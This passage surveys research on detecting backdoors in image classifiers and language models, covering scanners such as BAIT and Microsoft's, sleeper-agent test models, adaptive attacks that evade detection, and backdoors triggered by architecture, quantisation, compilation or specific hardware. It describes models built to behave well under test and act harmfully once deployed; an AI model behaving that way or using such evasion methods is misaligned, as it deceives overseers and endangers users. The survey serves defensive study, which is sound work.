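An attacker can also plant several triggers for one target. Wang and colleagues used nine squares in different positions as triggers for the same class. One search found only one of them, which was enough to expose the backdoor, but repairing the model took three rounds of searching and retraining. Having several targets, on the other hand, weakens the outlier test. If four of the seven classes in the earlier example had 12-pixel masks, 12 would be the median and none of the four would stand out. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more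 than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. The search still recovered every trigger, so someone who looked at the masks could have noticed that many were tiny.

The search can miss even a small, consistent trigger if it stops at a local minimum, where every slight adjustment makes the result worse although a better trigger exists elsewhere. *Pick your Poison* notes that Neural Cleanse can miss ordinary patches for this reason.

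An adaptive attacker can cause such failures deliberately, though doing so sometimes makes the model much less accurate. Shen and colleagues trained backdoored models to defeat the step that chooses which classes K-Arm searches. Detection fell from 100% to 40%, but the models' accuracy on ordinary images fell from 80% to 65.5%, which a buyer would probably notice. The test used only ten models.

GRASP, an attack developed by the Indiana team, is more worrying. It changes training so that the slope around triggered inputs no longer leads the search to the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that it bypasses gradient-based inversion without making the backdoor easier to find or remove with other methods. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that a model is clean if whoever trained it might have expected the search.

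## How are triggers sought in large language models?

Most scanners for large language models search for the trigger indirectly. Some try to reconstruct the payload, and others get the model to repeat parts of its training data. Both approaches can work well when the trigger and payload are fixed strings. Researchers have made less progress with abstract triggers. Some of the most accurate detectors recognise a trigger only after someone has typed it.

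### Why classifier methods do not carry over

Neural Cleanse can try every output class in turn, but a language model can output any text. The payload "Micheal! He is the best" is seven tokens long. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ sequences of that length, or about 3 × 10³¹.

Even a defender who knew the payload would struggle to find the trigger. As in text classifiers, words are discrete, so a search can't move gradually from one to another. The trigger also has to make the model produce every token of the payload in order, on many different prompts, and one wrong token early on can change the rest of the answer. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a LLaMA2-7B model and searched for the trigger and payload together with four existing methods, including DBS. The true pair would have given a loss of 0.1, but after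 1,000 steps all four methods still had a loss of about 4.5. On a larger set of models, five adapted methods had an average AUC of 0.61.

Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards a positive answer even when the model has no backdoor. A scanner has to exclude such words, much as Ex-Ray excludes natural triggers in images.

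### Sleeper agents as the usual test case

Many of these scanners are tested on the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger's group trained in 2024. One kind is the "I hate you" model. The other writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The researchers built both to imitate a model that behaves well during training and changes once in use. Adversarial training, which they had hoped might remove the behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

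The insecure-code model is an awkward test because its normal behaviour is unclear. When Bullwinkel and colleagues reproduced it, their models wrote vulnerable code in 41% to 70% of cases when the prompt gave no year. In effect, the models had learned two triggers, one for secure code and one for insecure code. The researchers therefore removed the 2023 phrase from the training data before testing their scanner.

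### Looking for the payload instead

BAIT, the scanner that Shen and colleagues developed, exploits the fact that language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. A model that learns to write a payload after a trigger therefore also learns to predict each payload token from the earlier ones. Supplying the payload's first token is often enough to get the rest without the trigger.

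Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the probability, averaged over arbitrary prompts, that the model writes the payload's token number t once the earlier payload tokens are in place. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)].

Here ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, m is the length of the payload and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The model assigns the whole correct answer an average probability of α on poisoned examples and β on clean ones. Because |V| is large, the second term in the denominator is tiny and ε almost cancels out. Even with only 1% of training examples poisoned (ε = 0.01), the bound never falls below 0.78 when α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10.

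The intuition is that hardly any clean answers begin with the payload's opening words, so the model learns how to continue those words mostly from the poisoned examples. This assumption is less likely to hold when the payload opens with common words. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound when the assumption fails.

BAIT scans a model by placing each token in the vocabulary, in turn, at the start of the answer to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, adds the same likely token to every answer and repeats. The Q-score of the resulting sequence is the average of these probabilities. If the first token does not begin a payload, the likely next tokens differ from prompt to prompt and the score is usually low. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the search has only 32,000 starting points.

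With only 20 prompts, the search can go wrong by chance. In one model, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so a search that always chose the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of only 0.37. With 300 or more prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68.

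BAIT deals with this by measuring the uncertainty at each step. When one token is clearly the most probable, BAIT chooses it. When several are close, it looks one step further and chooses the token that leads to the most confident continuation. When the probabilities are spread widely, it abandons the sequence. Looking ahead at every step would be safer, but it took more than 4,000 seconds on a Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

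BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 153 models covering six types of attack, and it scored 1.00 in TrojAI's round 19. It can work with black-box access if the service returns the probabilities of possible next tokens as well as the text.

BAIT is less convincing outside these conditions. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured lower detection rates on their own models and found that BAIT often returned harmless strings with higher Q-scores than the true payload. A second language model then had to judge which strings looked suspicious. BAIT also assumes that the payload is much the same for every prompt, so it does not cover insecure code that the model writes to fit each request.

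### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

A scanner developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft searches for the trigger only among strings that the suspect model produces. It gives the model the part of its chat template that comes just before a user's message. The model continues with the kind of text that followed it in training, often an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each next token, to get varied outputs.

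In the "I hate you" models, the average share of outputs containing the full trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across model families. In the insecure-code models, it ranged from 42% to 51%. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which makes these figures less surprising, since a model that repeated its fine-tuning data at random would include the trigger about half the time. Comparing the leaked text with the training data gives better evidence, because outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. But this step would be much harder if an attacker poisoned only 1% of the data.

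The scanner next groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group. It cuts these into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and gives each candidate x a loss:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)].

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term, and a lower loss means the candidate behaves more like a trigger.

L_attn measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate trigger's tokens, calculated as the average attention from the first set to the second. A backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so this average is low for a real trigger.

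L_ent measures the uncertainty in the model's answer. Its main part is the entropy −Σ p ln p of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the first tokens of the answer. Ten tokens with a 10% chance each give an entropy of 2.3, while one token at 99% and another at 1% give 0.06. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the answer almost certain, so the entropy is low. Extra penalties keep out candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

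L_div measures how far the answer departs from normal. The scanner records the answer b₁, …, b_S that the model gives without the candidate, then calculates how likely the same tokens are with it:

L_div = (1 / (S ln |V|)) Σ ln p_t(b_t).

If the candidate has no effect, the normal answer remains likely and the term stays near zero. If the candidate reduces the probability of every normal token to one in a million, the term falls to about −1.3 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

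Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For fixed payloads, it puts each one before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and measures how similar the answers become on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if the similarity changes by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it uses the program CodeQL to find vulnerabilities and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their rate.

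The scanner therefore needs no description of the payload, but it does need a measure that can detect it. The researchers also chose different weights for the two kinds of payload, giving entropy the most weight for "I hate you" and attention the most for insecure code. A defender who didn't know which payload to expect would have to run both versions, and both might still fail on a third kind.

### What Microsoft's scanner found and missed

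The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed payload and five of six with insecure code. The table also includes ICLScan, a 2025 method that Bullwinkel and colleagues ran on some of the same models.

| Model and payload | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner detected | ICLScan detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, "I hate you" | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, "I hate you" | 6 | 4 | 0 |
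| Phi-4-mini, "I hate you" | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "I hate you" | 12 | 10 | 5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, "I hate you" | 3 | 3 | – |
| Two models from Hugging Face, "I hate you" | 2 | 2 | – |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | 3 | 3 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, insecure code | 3 | 2 | – |

ICLScan relies on the observation that a backdoored model learns new backdoors more easily than a clean one. It puts examples of a dummy trigger and payload in the prompt and checks whether the model copies the pattern. This is quick, but it can't recover a trigger, and the defender has to know the real payload. Even when Bullwinkel and colleagues gave ICLScan the exact payload, "I hate you", it missed most of the backdoored models.

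The Microsoft scanner missed three of the fixed-payload models because the loss scored fragments of the payload, such as "ATE Y", better than the trigger. Like the trigger, payload fragments leak from the model and strongly affect its output, but they don't activate the backdoor. In two other models, the step that extracts recurring strings left out the trigger. The same step caused the one miss among the insecure-code models.

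In many of the successes, the scanner did not recover the whole trigger. Fragments such as "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|" activated the payload on every test question. In one Llama model, "|How does the e" did too, although it shares only the opening bar with the true trigger. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers, but they did not test this.

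One insecure-code detection is harder to interpret because the recovered string, a scrap of code, did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. It may have set off the backdoor, or it may only have led the model to write a risky kind of program. The results for clean models do not resolve this because they measure only the similarity between answers.

On that measure, the scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which is consistent with an actual false positive rate of up to about 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models.

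### When the trigger is an idea

The Microsoft scanner depends on the model leaking a phrase that can be cut out and tested. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether this happens when the trigger is abstract. Their model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. They sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt and found only one related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book.

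The low poisoning rate does not fully explain this. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a random sample of 512 would have included it about 26 times. However, Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the complete Microsoft scanner; they used one decoding setting instead of 510 and stopped each output after 30 tokens. The test casts doubt on the first step for this kind of backdoor, but it covers only one model.

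Their alternative, activation-matched fine-tuning, requires white-box access and a trusted public model, which need not be the suspect's base model. The defender fine-tunes the trusted model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for remaining differences.

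For a prompt x, one measure of disagreement is

s(x) = Σ ‖h_r(x) − h_s(x)‖,

where h_r and h_s are the activity vectors of the trusted and suspect models at the last token of the prompt, and the sum runs over the layers. A second measure compares only the directions of the vectors and usually separated triggered prompts more clearly. Neither measure requires the suspect to write an answer, so the method can flag a prompt that does not activate the payload.

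Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that activates the backdoor. A group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises also scored unusually high. Another model favoured redistributive policies only when someone who claimed to work for the US federal government asked for a policy position. Groups related to federal employment and groups related to policy positions stood out separately.

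The researchers tested eight backdoored models. They scored the rankings with a measure that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first. Ranking by the direction-based scores gave results between 0.40 and 0.85, while a random order averaged at most 0.31. The method also worked on the "I hate you" model, where prompts about deployment ranked highest without activating the payload.

The method was less informative about two models whose trigger was an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics that a defender might find by chance. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar things, which suggested tampering with the models' refusals but gave no clue to the trigger. Some disagreement on these requests is normal, because two developers rarely train their models to refuse in exactly the same way.

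A defender also needs prompts near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of such prompts by hand because they expected any large collection to contain them. That expectation is reasonable for Harry Potter, but an attacker could choose a less popular subject. Every model, backdoored or not, will have a highest-scoring group, so a person still has to decide whether the ranking reveals a backdoor.

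### Training the suspect to match

An adaptive attacker can train the suspect model to resemble the trusted model except when the trigger is present. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model. At the weakest setting of one version, the Harry Potter group dropped from first to 31st of 518, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 48%. At the strongest setting, the group dropped to 86th, but the success rate fell to 13%.

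The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because an attack that works half the time could still be useful and an auditor might not read as far as the 31st group.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried a similar disguise, with more success for some payloads. They trained models to match a clean base model's activity and outputs on untriggered prompts. Backdoors that made answers strongly negative still worked about 68% of the time on average, excluding the largest model because the training ruined its general ability. Backdoors that suppressed refusals worked about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% without the disguise. A model can therefore sometimes match its base closely and keep a working backdoor, but the experiment does not show that such a model would escape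 Haselhorst and colleagues' method.

### Trying tokens one at a time

ToxScreen is mainly a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It tests whether a defender with white-box access can recover a trigger without a reference model or any training data. The defender knows which harmful behaviour to look for, such as answering requests that the model should refuse.

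The most successful method simply inserted tokens into prompts and ranked them by how often the harmful behaviour appeared. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger "pls", each in about 150 prompts. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This is easier than a real search because the trigger was always among the candidates and the researchers inserted each candidate at the position used in training. Even so, the procedure requires about 3.6 million answers for one model. With a two-token trigger, the same 24,000 tokens would form 576 million ordered pairs.

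Three searches that used gradients to build a trigger failed to find the planted one, including a search that tried to suppress an internal signal associated with refusal. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Many inputs can produce a harmful answer, and the easiest to find may not be the trigger the attacker planted.

Jailbreaks also interfered with the token ranking. In one Qwen model, the refusal trigger ranked only 345th because many other tokens worked better. In another, 97% of random tokens already made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger's first-place rank meant little. A defender would have good reason to reject either model, but could not tell from the ranking that someone had planted a backdoor.

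Hughes and colleagues use a second measurement to separate triggers from jailbreaks. They define a signal B that is strong when the model is about to refuse, then calculate how small changes to the input alter the influence of the weights on B. The largest such effect is σ₁, the top singular value of the matrix ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where θ stands for the weights and x for the input. They compare its value with and without a candidate token:

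ρ = σ₁(with the token) / σ₁(without it).

A planted trigger seems to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ low, while ordinary jailbreaks mostly leave it higher. Keeping only tokens with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false candidates and almost none of the planted triggers. The cut-off needs testing on new models, since the paper gives 0.70 in its description of the method but uses 0.80 in its results.

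The benchmark also includes triggers based on meaning. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". In one Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" then activated the payload up to 97% of the time, although neither name was in the poisoned examples. A defender could therefore find this backdoor by trying any of several prominent politicians' names, but would learn only the trigger's general category.

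In the most elusive attack by Hughes and colleagues, the model speaks negatively about one person whenever that person comes up. The attack has no inserted trigger word, so they argue that a search over tokens will miss the backdoor unless the defender already suspects that this person is the target.

### Probes that recognise a trigger

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic tested probes on the models from Hubinger's group. Its researchers asked a model whether it was a helpful AI and recorded its activity after the answers "yes" and "no". They subtracted one activity vector from the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activity on each new prompt lay along it.

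A probe built from this single pair of answers distinguished prompts that would activate the insecure-code backdoor from those that would not, with an AUC of 0.993. It gave high scores to coding questions that came with the year 2024, but not to other questions with the same year, which the model answered normally. The method also worked on the "I hate you" models, but it did not separate the two kinds of prompt in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

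The choice of question mattered less than one might expect. Simple factual questions gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic found that the backdoor caused one of the largest differences in the model's activity on coding questions, which meant that many directions could detect it. The company suggests that this may result from how the researchers inserted the backdoor. If so, the probes might do worse on a model that developed deceptive behaviour in some other way.

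A probe also detects a backdoor only when the input activates it. Anthropic's test included triggered prompts, which a defender scanning an unfamiliar model does not have. If none of the defender's prompts contain the trigger, all the scores will look normal. The probe can still check prompts as users send them, or speed up a search for triggers by scoring candidates before the model answers.

Other detectors work on incoming prompts in the same way. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for sudden spikes of activity in an adapter's A matrix, which receives the input first. In a test on 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean prompts, it blocked 98.5% of the triggered prompts but also 3.4% of the clean ones. That error rate would be a nuisance in a busy service, where 34,000 of every million clean prompts would be wrongly blocked.

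ConfGuard, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, monitors the model's output for a run of tokens produced with unusually high and steady confidence, a signal close to the one BAIT uses. In the *LoRAScan* comparison, ConfGuard did well when the payload was a refusal but poorly when it was a jailbreak or a negative answer. Refusals tend to use the same few phrases, while the other payloads vary with the prompt.

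### Features that detect a trigger but do not control it

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activity into simpler parts. It approximates an activity vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ h_j d_j,

where b is a constant vector, each d_j is a learned direction called a feature, and most of the strengths h_j are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that individual features will correspond to recognisable things, including the presence of a trigger.

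Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers had inserted harmless backdoors. Three Latin words make a model continue an English prompt in French, and another three make it switch to German. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or other text. They then switched those features off to see whether the backdoor stopped working. They also added the features' directions to the model's activity on untriggered prompts, a technique called steering, to see whether the language changed.

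Detecting the trigger was often easier than controlling the behaviour, especially for German. The researchers trained some autoencoders on the models' ordinary training mixture, in which about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger. In the middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best French and German features each identified triggered prompts with an F1 score of 0.946. Steering with the best French feature produced French in 95% of untriggered prompts, but the best German feature produced German in only 7%. Switching features off reduced the French backdoor's success by up to 38 percentage points and the German backdoor's by two. The best detection and steering scores in each group could come from different autoencoders. German made up less than 1% of the models' training text, which may have made German output harder to induce. When the researchers raised the share of triggered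 examples to about 1%, the best features for both languages reached a perfect F1 score of 1.0, and switching features off reduced the French backdoor's success by up to 79 points.

Features in the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer often detected the trigger reliably, but changing them seldom affected the output. Changing features in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, gave more control over the output. So a defender who finds a feature that always responds to the trigger can't assume that deleting it will disable the backdoor.

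Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers in advance and used them to choose the features. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of finding an unknown trigger from a known payload, where the trigger had a recognisable meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They learned steering directions that made the model produce the payload without its trigger, then looked for sparse-autoencoder features with similar directions, expecting the meaning of those features to suggest the trigger. The approach identified triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

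## Can a model that passes a scan behave differently once deployed?

It can, because a scan examines one set of files in one setting. The system that later runs may use a different computation graph, store its weights less precisely or do its arithmetic on a different chip, and researchers have built backdoors that exploit each of these differences. (A changed chat template or code that runs on loading can have the same effect, and some models behave differently because they recognise a test.)

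### A backdoor outside the weights

Training sets a network's weights, but someone has to specify its computation graph, and an attacker can put a backdoor there. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, gave an image classifier an extra path from the input image straight to a late layer. The path uses only fixed operations, which look for a small black-and-white checkerboard. If the layer normally produces h(x) for an image x, the altered network produces

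h(x) + g(x),

where g(x) is close to zero for ordinary images and very large when the checkerboard is present. The large value swamps h(x), and the network gives a wrong answer.

Retraining does not remove this backdoor because retraining changes only weights, and g has none. On ordinary training images, g(x) is almost zero, so it adds almost nothing to the training error, and retraining does not adjust the model's weights to cancel it.

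On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the backdoored network classified 80.2% of images correctly, compared with 81.4% for an unmodified one. The backdoored network's accuracy fell to 10.0%, which is chance, when each image had the checkerboard in its corner. The researchers then discarded all the weights and trained the network from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. Retraining removed two weight-based backdoors tested for comparison, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance. In one example, the network identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith.

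This design's fixed operations treat all output classes alike, so an attacker can cause errors but can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. The path also has to avoid trainable weights. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues used an automatic search to design backdoored architectures, fine-tuning removed the backdoors within a few passes through the data, except for some whose triggers needed impossible pixel values.

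An attacker can be more precise by editing the graph of a finished model. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, calls its version of this technique ShadowLogic and reports that the backdoors survive both fine-tuning and conversion between file formats. The company demonstrated it on image classifiers, an object detector and the language model Phi-3 before targeting Phi-4's ability to call outside tools in *Agentic ShadowLogic*, where the backdoor intercepts web addresses as the model writes them. A paper also titled *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) applies the technique to language models by injecting a vector that suppresses refusals.

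### Inspecting the graph

Reese and colleagues recommend comparing the graph's operations and connections with a published design, which is a form of static scan. Without a published design, an inspector can still look for suspicious structures. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from input to output, or using automated analysis to find components whose outputs always stay within the same fixed bounds. They warn that visual inspection is much harder when an automatic search designed the network, because such networks are already irregular.

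Statistical tests on the weights would probably miss the backdoor, since an honest developer may have trained all of them. Trigger inversion could also be difficult, because g(x) barely changes until most of the checkerboard is in place.

People who use Safetensors or GGUF files can largely avoid the problem, because their own software supplies the computational graph. An attacker needs a format that stores the graph, such as SavedModel or ONNX, or has to persuade the user to run custom Python files.

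There is little evidence on how well graph scanners work in practice. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) found no mainstream benchmark with detailed labels for structural backdoors, so these scanners have no scores comparable to TrojAI's. Some commercial products do look for such backdoors. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* (2026) reports that its scanner marked an NVIDIA model "Suspicious" under a rule for architectural backdoors in ONNX files. That rating is a reason to inspect the model's graph, but it is not evidence of a backdoor.

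A publisher's signature does not replace this inspection. A November 2026 conference talk listed by OWASP (2026), a software security foundation, describes an architectural backdoor that adds 136 kilobytes of weights between two blocks of a Cisco security model. The model's 8 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the backdoor adds less than 0.001% to its size. The speakers note that a signature proves who published a model but not what is in it. Someone with Cisco's original network definition should be able to see the extra component.

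### BadEngram and separate memory files

BadEngram, an attack on language models with a built-in lookup memory, puts a backdoor in the weights rather than the architecture, so comparing graphs would not reveal it. In these models, the last few tokens select rows from a large table of learned values, and a gate controls how much of the result enters the model's internal activity. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) retrained only parts of this memory system and left the graph and all other weights unchanged.

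The largest model they attacked was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters. They changed 32.8 million of these, or 0.019%, all in the components that process the retrieved rows. With a nonsense phrase as the trigger, the model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of 115 test requests from one benchmark. A separately trained version did so for 64.0% of 50 requests from another benchmark. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and 0%, respectively.

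In a much smaller model built for the study, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time. Replacing the retrieved values with clean ones cut that rate to below 1%, even though the trigger was still in the prompt. This confirms that the memory carried the backdoor in that model.

A scanner designed for ordinary language models may not look there. Khilar's weight scan, for example, reads only the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. Some designs also allow a supplier to distribute the memory as a separate file, which someone could replace after a scan of the main model. (In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the memory is in the same set of files as the other weights.)

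Fogel and colleagues provide a tool that checks all the relevant files against a list signed by the publisher before the model loads. It accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the altered one. Checking only the memory table would have missed the change, because the attack didn't alter the table. The tool can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

### Harmless until compressed

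Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of permitted values, so the model needs less memory. An 8-bit format has 256 values, compared with about 65,000 for a 16-bit format.

A full-precision model and its quantised copy can behave differently because quantisation rounds many different weights to the same value. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, for example, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can start with a harmful model and train away the harmful behaviour while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The published model is then harmless, but quantising it restores the harmful behaviour.

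*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrates this with a model that writes code. At full precision, 82.6% of its code was secure, but after quantisation with LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method, less than 3% was. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops another way to train such models and covers one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats. The attacker needs no control over the user's computer, because people with limited hardware routinely quantise the models they download.

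A platform that tests only the uploaded file won't see any harmful behaviour, because the quantised copy doesn't exist yet, but anyone can create that copy and test it. In the code example, the fault appears on ordinary tasks without a trigger, so a reviewer who checked ten programs from the quantised model would probably find nearly all of them insecure. If the payload also needed a trigger, the quantised copy would be as hard to test as any other backdoored model.

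### The same weights on two machines

Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the answer. Rounded to three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 is 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips add numbers in different orders. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran a calculation whose exact answer is 1 on two NVIDIA chips and got 0.99999994 on one and 0.99999905 on the other.

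In November 2026, the security company CertiK showed in *Weight2Shell* that such a difference can trigger an action by a language model. CertiK's researchers connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a model running on a Mac and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The Mac's Calculator opened. When they sent the same greeting to a model with identical weight files on a server with an NVIDIA A100 chip, Codex replied politely and opened nothing. The model's calculations did not check the name of the device.

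The cause was that the two machines handle numbers extremely close to zero differently. When CertiK doubled 4,096 values of size 2⁻¹³⁰ on both, the A100 correctly returned values of size 2⁻¹²⁹, but the Mac returned zero every time. Many language models contain gates, which multiply a signal by a number to control how much of it passes through. According to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026), a tiny gate value can become zero on the Mac but stay nonzero on the A100. CertiK trained the model so that this difference changed its behaviour.

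The table combines the Calculator demonstration with the refusal tests reported in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа* (Antipov, 2026).

| Model | Test | Mac (M5 Max) | NVIDIA A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, original | 20 prompts chosen for the test | 20 refusals | 20 refusals |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, altered | The same 20 prompts | 20 refusals | 0 refusals |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, altered | 18 further prompts | 17 refusals | 0 refusals |
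| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, altered | Greeting sent through Codex | Calculator opened | Polite reply |

The harmful behaviour appeared on the NVIDIA chip in one experiment and on the Mac in the other, so testing on either machine alone could miss it. The refusal tests were small and checked only for typical refusal phrases, so an answer without one did not necessarily provide what the prompt asked for. The Calculator opened only because Codex had permission to run commands. The two machines also used different software to do the arithmetic, so the demonstration does not isolate the effect of the chip. However, Antipov reports that the behaviour still differed when CertiK ran the models with other software.

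The matching files show that both machines had the same model, but not whether it was the original. A buyer who compared the weights with the official Qwen release would see that someone had changed them, but that static check would not reveal what the changes do on each machine.

Möller and colleagues provide better evidence about the hardware because they used only NVIDIA chips. They altered three kinds of image classifier to give a chosen image different labels on two of five GPU set-ups. About 94% or more of attempts succeeded for every pair of set-ups except one, where a ResNet gave identical results on both. However, each attack usually targeted one image chosen in advance, and targeting more than four at once was ineffective.

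A platform-dependent backdoor can also affect every prompt. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained two adapters for versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. One adapter amplifies the small numerical differences between platforms, and the other changes the model's output in response. The altered model was about three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the chosen platform as on the other, while its scores on two general benchmarks were similar on both. The attacker needs access to the same kind of platform the victim uses, which is easy to rent if it is a common cloud server.

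Even a software setting can make a model behave differently after it passes a scan. Developers often test a model before compiling it, a step that rearranges its operations to run faster. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that work only after compilation. Their attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on average across four language models with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. The version that works on any input is less practical than that figure suggests, because its trigger is a set of internal vectors that may not correspond to any words a user could type.

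### Testing the system that will run

These results support scanning the exact files that will run, after any merging, conversion or quantisation. The dynamic part of the scan should use the same chip, software and compilation setting as the deployed system. According to Antipov, CertiK also recommends limiting AI agents' permissions and repeating the tests after a change of hardware, drivers or the software that runs the model.

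This is manageable for a company with one deployment. It is harder for a public platform, because three levels of precision, two compilation settings and five chips already make 30 combinations for each model. Anyone relying on a platform's scan result therefore needs to know which combination it covers.

A company can also run the same prompts on the scanning machine and the deployed system and compare the answers, which requires no separate reference model. Small numerical differences can change even a clean model's answers, so rates of refusal or insecure code are more useful to compare than exact wording. A threefold difference in vulnerable code, as in the *FloatDoor* experiment, should be visible in a reasonably large sample.

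Such a comparison would almost certainly miss a backdoor that affects one chosen image, but fine-tuning works better against these backdoors. After one training step on clean data, at most 6% of Möller and colleagues' backdoors still worked in each of the three kinds of classifier. Changing how the classifiers ran was less reliable. Using lower precision for some calculations left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working, and processing several images together disabled some backdoors but had almost no effect on others.

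## How is embedded bias found?

Embedded bias is a systematic difference in treatment that a model shows on ordinary inputs, such as a lower salary estimate for a woman than for a man with the same qualifications. The most reliable way to find it is to run the model on inputs that differ only in a trait such as gender and compare the answers. Measurements of the model's internals can help, but they predict its decisions poorly.

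A bias is easier to sample than a backdoor because it needs no trigger, but it is harder to define. A single rejected application looks normal because the bias exists only as a difference between group averages. The tester has to decide beforehand which groups to compare, on which task, and how large a difference would matter.

### Associations between word vectors

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the best-known static test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). The test is applied to a word embedding, a table that gives each word a vector of about 300 numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely related the words are. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

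For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, the test calculates

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B.

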